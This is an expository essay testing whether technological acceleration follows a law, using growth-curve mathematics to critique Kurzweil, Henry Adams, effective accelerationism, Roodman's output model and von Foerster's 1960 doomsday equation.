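# Is technological acceleration a law of history? Projecting growth curves from the Stone Age to superhuman machines

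## Growth curves and the argument built on them

Technological acceleration is an increase in the speed at which people invent things, produce goods or process information. The economic researcher David Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world economic output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Some writers make the much stronger claim that the speed-up began with the first stone tools, or with life itself, or with the Big Bang, and that the same curve leads within decades to machines more capable than people.

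They get from the past to such machines by extrapolation, which means carrying a pattern beyond the period the data cover. How far anyone can trust an extrapolation depends on whether the pattern is a trend or a law. A trend has held in a particular time and place and may stop, whereas a law states what must happen whenever certain conditions hold. World population growth seemed to follow a law of acceleration for a long time, but its rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020.

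### The argument in four steps

Its defenders word the argument differently, but it usually comes to this:

1. Some measure of information processing or invention has accelerated since the first stone tools.
2. One process lies behind the whole curve.
3. That process will continue.
4. So superhuman machines will arrive around a date that one can read off the curve.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) defends the whole argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The first technologies, "sharp edges, fire, the wheel", took tens of thousands of years, he writes; by 1000 CE a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In a talk on the website Edge, he starts the list with stone tools. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that every evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating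 returns. When one method reaches its limits, he expects another to take over. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts an AI that can do everything a human being can in 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence in 2045.

The "will" in the conclusion can be read as a claim of inevitability or of likelihood. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, separate people who think the transformation inevitable from people who think it merely likely. They put the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the more cautious group because in 2009 he attached two conditions, that present trends continue and that superhuman intelligence is technically possible. His second condition points to a gap in the four steps. Computing power per dollar, for example, could rise for centuries without producing a machine that reasons, if reasoning also required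 something else. The argument therefore needs a further premise that connects the growing quantity to what machines can do.

Critics make two main objections. The first is that the argument assumes its conclusion, since its defenders name no mechanism that drove acceleration in every era and must keep driving it. The second is that its defenders neither specify a measured quantity and its growth rate nor explain why more growth is desirable.

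Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "singularity" for the prospect of superhuman machines, wrote in 1983 that the process leading there could not yet be predicted and was "not important", according to Fisher and Severini. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists quantities that different authors take to be accelerating, including intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through matter, and simple counts of milestones.

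### The periods

Three periods come up repeatedly. The Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, began with the first stone tools. The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, according to *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026). The Neolithic, or New Stone Age, began with farming roughly 10,000 years ago, though the date varies by region. The table of milestones in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives 10,071 years before 2000, but that figure is an average over a cluster of events, so it is less precise than it looks. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and was well under way by 1820.

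These lengths are very unequal. Farming takes up the last 0.3% of the time since Lomekwi, and industry less than a hundredth of one percent. Data are scarcer for earlier periods. Roodman starts his main series of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, in 10,000 BCE because he finds older figures too conjectural. Even his opening figure of $1.6 billion is the product of two estimates, four million people and $400 per person.

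### Four kinds of growth

"Accelerating" covers several kinds of curve, and they lead to very different places. Here are four quantities that all start at 1:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 each step) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Exponential (doubles each step) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic (growth rate rises with size) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | infinite |
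| S-curve (ceiling of 100) | 1 | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 84 | 91 |

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, so its doubling time never changes. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the tale of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Half the board comes to about 4 billion grains, a large field's worth, and the full board to 18 million trillion. He uses the story to show how a trend can go unnoticed and then explode. This is a fair description of what people notice, but the curve itself has no turning point. Every square, early or late, holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. Where an exponential graph appears to bend depends on its vertical scale.

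In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The hyperbolic quantity in the table takes 5 steps to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 steps to reach 4, then 1.25 to reach 8. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 10 steps. For most of those steps, the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest number in the table. Kurzweil claims that computing follows a curve between exponential and hyperbolic growth, a "double" exponential in which the growth rate also grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date.

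An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The S-curve in the table reaches 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5 in its first three steps, while pure doubling gives 2, 4 and 8. Someone with data only up to that point, and measurement errors of even 10%, cannot tell the two curves apart. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence against a future ceiling.

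### What logarithmic axes do

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced, as 1, 2 and 3 are on an ordinary axis. With a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth becomes a straight line, an S-curve bends over towards the horizontal, and hyperbolic growth still curves upward.

Roodman plots his output series in three ways. On ordinary axes, it is flat for millennia and then nearly vertical. With a logarithmic vertical axis, it still curves upward and a straight line fits it badly, so growth since 10,000 BCE has not been exponential. In the third plot, the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and measures time backward from 2047, with equal distances between 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date. A straight line fits this plot very well, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from the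 line.

The graph is impressive, but both axes need careful reading. The horizontal axis gives the first nine thousand years the same width as ninety recent ones, and it can't be drawn until someone picks an end date. Roodman took his date, 2047, from a separate statistical fit, but a reader can't discover it from the graph. The vertical axis makes large differences look small. On a scale from $1 billion to $100 trillion, a doubling of world output moves a point by 6% of the graph's height.

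Extending the line puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Output grows about sixtyfold each time the time left before 2047 shrinks by a factor of ten, so the line rises without limit and never reaches that date.

### One equation and the time to infinity

A single equation covers most of these cases:

g = s × y^B

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to world population in 1960, and later models in which people and ideas drive each other's growth lead to similar equations. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic. If B is below 0, the growth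 rate falls as size increases, and at B = −1 growth is linear. No value of B gives an S-curve, because growth under this equation may slow but never levels off at a maximum.

When B is above 0, the time left before the formula gives infinity follows in a few lines. The trick is to track x = y^(−B) instead of y. As y grows without limit, x shrinks to zero. By the chain rule x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −B × y^(−B) × g = −B × y^(−B) × s × y^B = −sB

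The powers of y cancel, so x falls by the same amount every year. If y starts at y₀, then x starts at y₀^(−B) and reaches zero after y₀^(−B) / (sB) years. The starting growth rate is g = s × y₀^B, which means that y₀^(−B) / s equals 1/g. Hence

time to infinity = 1 / (B × g)

For an economy that now grows at 2% a year:

| B | A doubling of size multiplies the growth rate by | First doubling takes | Time to infinity |
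|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 29 years | about 91 years |
| 0 | 1 | 35 years | never |

The three economies differ little over the first doubling, so someone with rough data for one generation might mistake any of them for another. The disagreement over long-run growth is largely about B, and estimating B requires a long record.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated the 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. Varying the estimate by up to two standard errors gives a range of 77 to 111 years around the 91. His model also allows for random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

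The simple formula gives a later date than 2047. A doubling between 2000 and 2019 means growth of about 3.7% a year, and with B = 0.55 this rate puts infinity around 2069, some fifty years after 2019. Reaching infinity in 2047 would require a 2019 growth rate of about 6.5%. Much of the gap presumably arises because the economy in 2019 was growing more slowly than Roodman's fitted curve implies for an economy of that size. He reports that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. So even with B fixed, the date shifts by about two decades depending on whether one starts from the curve or from the latest data.

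### Two meanings of "singularity"

A mathematical singularity is the date at which a fitted formula gives an infinite value. Von Foerster and his colleagues jokingly put theirs on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed without the population becoming infinite. Roodman still sees value in such results, because he reads an infinity as a sign that a model has left the range in which it is accurate and that some neglected factor has begun to matter. One such factor is delay. Inventions take time to spread, which is enough to prevent an infinity but not very large numbers. Another factor is natural resources. When Roodman added resources that a growing economy depletes, simulated output rose sharply and then collapsed.

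A technological singularity is a supposed future break in human history caused by runaway technological progress, usually through superhuman machines. Eden finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of it. One route to it is an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. Writers disagree about where the word "singularity" comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, while Eden traces it to black holes. The earliest known use is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about "some essential singularity in the history of the race". This perhaps favors the mathematical origin, since "essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics.

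Neither kind of singularity implies the other. Von Foerster's formula goes to infinity but doesn't involve machines. Kurzweil predicts a rupture in human history, yet he writes that mathematically "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". An exponential curve doesn't single out any date, so he must base his date for the rupture on something else, such as an estimate of the computing needed to match human brains.

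In 2026 some technology leaders began using the word "singularity" for the present. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Elon Musk and the founders of the payments company Stripe as saying that the world has entered it, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October to expect rapid change. Introducing the speech in his newsletter, he wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). They mean the technological kind, and their evidence is recent. Incorporations through Stripe's service more than doubled from January, but that period is too short to show which of the curves above fits best. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an AI model, which Kahn says addressed more than 370 outstanding problems.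 The papers are direct evidence of what machines can do, and that evidence doesn't depend on any growth trend since the Stone Age.

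## The view that acceleration is a law of evolution

The belief that progress speeds up by law is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams quantified it in the first decade of the twentieth century, when the machines that impressed him were steamships and dynamos. Kurzweil later gave it a mechanism and equations, and in 2022 a group of technology enthusiasts tried to base it on thermodynamics. They all think that technology continues something much older than humans, and that speeding up is part of its nature.

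### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal power

In *A Law of Acceleration*, which he dated 1904, Adams started from a quantity he could measure, the useful power the world got from coal, and estimated that it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the increase came from better engines, since a ton of coal gave three or four times as much power at the end of the period as at the start. On his figures, coal tonnage doubled only about every fourteen or fifteen years. He tested the ten-year rate on ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could travel on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving this every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

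Adams then carried the rate backward, applying his law to a hundred thousand years on the basis of sixty years of data. He was comfortable as far back as 1820. For the eighteenth century he wrote that "theory may assume what it likes", suggested a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years, and kept a similar rate back to 1400 to save trouble. His evidence for prehistory was a stone arrowhead, which he called "as convincing as a steam-engine". But an arrowhead shows only that somebody made tools. Measuring a rate of change requires finds from at least two dates, and showing that the rate rose requires at least three.

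By 1909 Adams had turned from coal to the history of thought. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided that history into phases, like those of ice, water and steam, and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. Squaring 300 gives 90,000 years for the preceding religious phase. Taking square roots gives an electric phase of about 17.5 years, ending in 1917, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". The date of 2025, which Fisher and Severini single out, comes from a variant in which the mechanical phase lasts a hundred years longer. Adams didn't commit himself on what would follow. Thought might become stationary, or it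 might change as completely as water does when it boils.

Both dates have passed, but a worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years gives 17 years. Counted as 3 centuries, the same period gives 1.7 centuries, which would end the electric phase around 2073. Counted as 3,600 months, it gives 60 months, or five years. Adams himself offered the scheme as an amateur's guess and invited physicists to replace it.

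The French Jesuit and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave a similar account with a religious ending. He held that evolution makes matter steadily more complex and more conscious, and that it converges on a final unity, the "Omega Point". His argument was more about the direction of evolution than its speed. Fisher and Severini report strong resemblances, and possibly a direct historical link, between his ideas and those of people who now expect a singularity.

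### Kurzweil's mechanism

Adams offered little explanation for his curve, but Kurzweil attributes acceleration to positive feedback, in which evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. DNA gave living things a record of earlier experiments. The Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago, established the basic body plans, after which organs such as the brain could evolve faster. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but they now use each generation of computers to design the next.

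For this feedback to work, something has to accumulate, which *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) calls order and defines as information that fits a purpose. Doubling a file of radiation readings adds data but no order, while a theory that unites several ideas may contain less information and more order. For living things the purpose is survival, and for a program that trades shares it is making money. The definition makes sense for one purpose at a time, but Kurzweil gives no unit for comparing the order in a bacterium's genome with the order in a trading program. Nobody can therefore plot order from the first cells to the present and check whether it grew exponentially.

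Kurzweil also answers the objection that growing order would violate the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in a closed system can't decrease. He points out that evolution is not a closed system and that it draws on the disorder around it for new variations. The reply is correct, but it shows only that order can increase, not that it must, and it doesn't give a rate.

The next part of the mechanism is economic. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it. Each computer chip gets more powerful for the same money, and manufacturers also make more chips. Kurzweil saw this in his own speech-recognition business. The previous version of a product sold for perhaps a quarter of the price of the latest one, and his company couldn't give away a version two generations old. Competitors who fell behind went out of business. He thinks people would have to "repeal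 capitalism" to stop the process.

This explains well why companies keep improving computers. It explains the whole curve less well, because it depends on markets, customers and investors, which did not exist when new body plans evolved in the Cambrian explosion. If competition between firms drives the growth of computing, and natural selection drove the growth of brains, Kurzweil needs a further reason to think that the two belong to one process with one law.

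Kurzweil answers the problem of limits by arguing that new paradigms replace old ones. By a paradigm he means a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. As it levels off, the pressure to find a replacement increases, research money flows to the alternatives, and usually one of them is already used in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them.

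Kurzweil avoids the naive mistake of projecting one technology's growth forever. But a series of S-curves can add up to almost any shape. Suppose each new method raises the ceiling tenfold. If a new method arrives every ten years, the ceilings grow exponentially. If each one takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, growth keeps slowing, even though a replacement always arrives eventually. A regular supply of equally large improvements would make the total exponential, and that regular supply is what Kurzweil set out to explain. Pressure to find a new method also doesn't guarantee that one exists.

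When technological growth is compared to that of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space, he replies that an evolutionary process has "relatively unbounded" resources: its own growing order and the variety of its surroundings. But he accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, so even on his account the law does not hold indefinitely. He expects this limit to matter within a couple of centuries.

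Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, compares biological and technological evolution by noting that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while engineers roughly double the capacity of computers every year. Adding a fixed volume per period is linear growth. Kurzweil could say that growth is exponential only in the process as a whole, when one kind of evolution gives way to a faster one. But in 2001 he wrote that exponential growth is a feature of "any evolutionary process", and on this evidence the growth of brains was an exception.

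### The forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's best data concern computing. He plotted the instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines belong to five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators (such as those used for the 1890 census), relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these.

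On a logarithmic axis, the points curved upward, whereas ordinary exponential growth would have formed a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. It took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001, he calculated, the industry was adding that much every day.

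This is evidence that progress in one technology can continue, and speed up, as several methods replace one another. But Kurzweil chose famous machines, which probably favors successful ones, and the evidence for the speed-up consists of only three doubling times. The series also begins in the industrial age, so it can't show how fast anything grew in foraging or farming societies.

### The model in equations

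Kurzweil sets out his mathematics in the 2001 essay and, more clearly, in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the speed of computation per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The simplest version makes two assumptions, that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

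V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

which is exponential growth. To see where the exponential comes from, divide by W. The growth rate is then c₁c₂, a constant with no W in it. In terms of the general equation g = s × y^B, Kurzweil has set the feedback exponent B to 0. He didn't estimate that value. It follows from making both relationships exactly proportional. If speed instead depended on knowledge as V = c₁W^(1+B), the growth rate would be c₁c₂W^B, and B could be anything.

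Small departures from zero make a large difference. Here is what happens to a stock of knowledge that starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would double it in a year:

| B | After 10 years | After 50 years | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 135,000 | no finite value | infinite after 14.4 years |
| 0 | 1,024 | 1.1 million billion | doubles every year forever |
| −0.1 | 194 | 3.2 million | doubling takes 4.5 years by year 50 and 7.9 by year 100 |

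Growth is exponential only when B is exactly zero. With B at −0.1, nobody would call the result a law of acceleration, and with B at 0.1 the formula reaches infinity after 14 years. Moving B closer to zero delays the departure from exponential growth but doesn't prevent it. At B = 0.01, the formula reaches infinity after 144 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came across this boundary using the same variables. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) found that V = W gives an exponential while V = W² gives an infinity at a finite date, and he was surprised that so small a change was enough. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solved the general case and confirmed that any exponent even slightly above 1 in the equation for dW/dt produces such an infinity.

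Kurzweil calls his proportional assumption conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm, each worth a factor of two, together give a factor of four. This is a reason to think B is above zero. On the other side, Moravec argues that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and that searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. Only measurement could show which effect is larger, and the answer might differ between periods.

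Moravec also considers a case without feedback. Suppose a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, without help from computers, and each addition multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Then knowledge grows linearly and speed grows exponentially, as in an ordinary Moore's law. An exponential rise in computer speed therefore doesn't prove that computers were speeding up their own improvement.

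### Adding resources

The simple version gives a constant doubling time, while the 49 machines had shortening ones. Kurzweil therefore adds a third quantity, N, the resources that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. The final formula in the 2001 version contains an error. It simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t², which makes the growth rate rise only linearly. The 2005 appendix gives the correct form.

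A more serious difficulty is that the equation for N leaves out the feedback that Kurzweil describes in words. He says that resources grow because computing has succeeded, but in the equation they grow with time regardless of what happens to computing. If N is made proportional to W to include this feedback, then dW/dt is proportional to W², B equals 1, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Even if resources responded only weakly to computing's success, B would be above zero.

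Kurzweil knows that equations of this type have singularities, and the appendix includes them. He sets them aside because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends to date fit a double exponential. In its place he proposes a network effect, under which each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

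This also gives a double exponential, but a small change to the equation reverses the result. Moravec solved the same equation, then squared the logarithmic factor and found that growth again became infinite in a finite time.

As for the trends, the data allow other curves. In the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the century, speed per $1,000 rises from 10⁻⁵ calculations per second in 1900 to about 10^9.4 in 2000, and the growth rate increases 3.4 times. A hyperbolic curve with B = 0.037 produces the same total growth and the same increase in the growth rate. The doubling times come out like this:

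| | Around 1930 | Around 1958 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's reading of the data | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| His double exponential | 2.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Hyperbolic curve, B = 0.037 | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

The second curve reaches infinity around 2042, but it fits the reported doubling times about as well as the first, so a century of computing data can't settle which equation is right. Kurzweil's argument from finite resources is a good reason to expect growth to slow at some point, but it also applies to his double exponential, which passes every finite limit a little later than the second curve does.

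The date of the singularity has a different basis. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 book's argument for 2045 as mainly an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much computation would seriously disrupt human society. Kurzweil says that hardware is not sufficient. He expects the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, so his prediction also depends heavily on a separate forecast about neuroscience.

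### Six epochs and the purpose of the universe

The equations describe computers. In the 2005 book Kurzweil extends the story to everything, and divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information resides:

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
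| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Machines that incorporate the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe "wakes up" | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create the next. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter to compute as well as physics permits. Kurzweil supports the sequence with a chart of milestones, on which the gaps between events keep getting shorter.

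The idea that each epoch builds on the last is reasonable from the second epoch onward, but it fits the first one badly. Atoms formed when the young universe cooled enough for nuclei to capture electrons, and nothing was copying itself or competing to survive. If evolution means variation and selection, there was none before life. Kurzweil defines evolution more widely, as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order", but this definition requires order to increase, so a period in which order fell would not be evolution and would not count against the law.

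If the law applies to every evolutionary process, it applies on other planets too, so we can test it by looking for other civilizations. Kurzweil reasons that within a few centuries of inventing computers, a civilization's intelligence begins to spread outward at close to the speed of light. If there were millions of civilizations, many would be far ahead of ours, and we should have noticed them. We haven't, so he concludes that there probably aren't any others and that "we are in the lead". He may be right, but he doesn't consider the possibility that technological civilizations are common and their acceleration usually stops. That explanation, unlike his, doesn't require Earth to be a very rare exception.

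Kurzweil goes well beyond forecasting and calls himself a "patternist". In *celebrating*, a collection of reissued essays, Kurzweil (2020) describes patterns of information as "the fundamental ontological reality" because they last. He argues that the particles in a human body change within weeks but the pattern persists, just as the water flowing around a rock in a stream is always new but keeps its shape.

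He raises an objection himself in the same collection. If someone scanned him in his sleep and built a perfect copy, the copy would have his pattern, but he would still be lying in bed and would not agree that his old body was no longer needed. So the pattern can't be all there is to being him. He leaves the puzzle open. In any case, the fact that patterns outlast particles doesn't imply that patterns tend to become more orderly, since a whirlpool can persist for years without doing so.

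At the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that "the purpose of life–and of our lives–is to evolve", and that the singularity is therefore the goal of our civilization and not a danger to be avoided. He says evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, and so towards what people have called God, though it never gets there. This plainly resembles Teilhard's view. Fisher and Severini object that Kurzweil turns an observation about hardware into a built-in aim of the universe, and so treats a likely future as an inevitable one. The 2001 essay supports their objection much better than the passage they cite, where Kurzweil says only that he had "sought to understand the meaning and purpose" of the upheaval around him.

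Kurzweil anticipated this charge. He says that words like "destiny" describe the end result, while his predictions rest on the growth of technology and its economic causes. If we accept this distinction, the forecast about computers depends on the data and the equations, not on whether patterns are the basic reality. But the claim that the outcome is the goal of civilization is then unsupported, because no growth rate can show that an outcome is a goal.

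Kurzweil's 2005 book already gave the dates 2029 and 2045, and tied the first to the Turing test, which checks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. The tone has changed, however. In 2005 he called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", while the publisher of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) describes him as arguing that people "can and will transform life on Earth profoundly for the better".

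### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, two of its pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), argue from physics rather than from Kurzweil's accumulation of order. They say that matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of it. In their view, life is one result, since replicating organisms use up energy faster. Intelligence is another, because it finds new sources of energy, and they consider capitalism a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilization grow. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, and their movement aims to follow this "will of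 the universe".

They rely on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which in turn uses relations that Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks derived in the 1990s. The central relation compares a sequence of changes in a system with the same sequence run backward:

probability forward / probability backward = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the system releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is a constant of nature. If Q is 10 times kT, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse. Changes that give off a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. England proposes that a system under a steady external drive may go through many such changes and end up in arrangements that look well adapted to absorbing energy from that drive.

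This formula is exponential in heat. Time doesn't appear in it, so it contains no growth rate, let alone a rising one. It also doesn't directly compare two futures, such as a planet with computers and a planet without. That comparison would also require knowing how easily matter can reach each future, and barriers can keep a system for a very long time in a state that dissipates very little. High dissipation doesn't require intelligence either. A forest fire leaves less life behind, yet it turns free energy into entropy faster than the forest did.

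England is more careful than the people who cite him. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 article in which England warned that the idea should seem "too simple an idea to be true". He noted, for example, that rare sequences with unusually little dissipation can dominate the averages the argument depends on.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, according to which average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. They infer that a society should protect variety and competition. But the theorem doesn't imply acceleration. In a population where half the organisms leave one offspring each, half leave two, and the young inherit their parents' type, average fitness starts at 1.5 and rises to 1.67, 1.80 and 1.89 over the next three generations. The gains shrink because the fitter type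 takes over and the variance disappears. Without new useful variation, average fitness levels off at 2. Lasting acceleration would require useful variation to arrive faster and faster, and Fisher's theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

The two writers argue at length against central control because they think it suppresses variety and slows progress, and they warn that keeping civilization static would end in catastrophe. This political position is coherent, but it implies that laws and institutions can change the growth curve, so in practice the writers don't treat growth as unstoppable.

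## The view that people and ideas drive each other

Several demographers and economists attribute acceleration to a loop between people and ideas. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and a larger output feeds more people, who have more ideas. A law of acceleration that runs from the Stone Age to the present needs a cause that worked among foragers as well as in factories. This loop could have, because it requires only that people learn from one another, not markets or computers. It is also simpler than two other explanations. Kurzweil's competition between firms is too recent to cover the whole period, and the physics of dissipation doesn't determine how fast change happens.

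In this view, a larger population gives everyone more ideas to use, because many people can use the same idea at the same time. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. Two farmers can't pull the same plow through two fields at once, but both can copy its design, and inventing it takes the same work whether ten people use it or ten million. If one person in a million invents something useful, a population of one million gets one invention, while a population of ten million gets ten, and everyone in it can use all ten.

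### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They began with the usual equation for a population of N individuals,

dN/dt = aN

where a is the growth rate. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as N rises, because the flies compete for food, and the population follows an S-curve. The authors argued that people are different because they communicate. People who can talk form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. Each new member strengthens that player, so the growth rate should rise with numbers:

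a = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the equation g = s × y^B again, with B = 1/k. In *News just in* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart draws a similar contrast with bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions but can't think.

The authors then took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and let the data choose the constants. They found k = 0.990, with an error of 0.009, which makes B just over 1. Whenever the population doubled, its growth rate doubled too. For any given year their formula is

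N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" missed the population estimates by about 7% on average. It gives hyperbolic growth, with population becoming infinite late in 2026. The paper predicted that people would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster picked the day by looking near the center of that range for a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday, according to *Science*'s news report, excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

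The fit was serious. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) calculates that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula does much worse when carried backward, putting the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper points this out and explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past.

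### What had happened by 13 November 2026

World population was around 8.3 billion in October, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, and in dozens of countries demographers now worry about too few births. A year before doomsday, the formula gives 179 billion. But it took a long time to go wrong. The actual figures up to 1990 in this table come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993):

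| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists follow-ups that include "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

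The growth rates give an earlier date. The formula requires growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, but actual growth was 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. Growth had therefore stopped rising with population by the 1970s. The population still stayed near the projected curve for about twenty years because it had started out above it.

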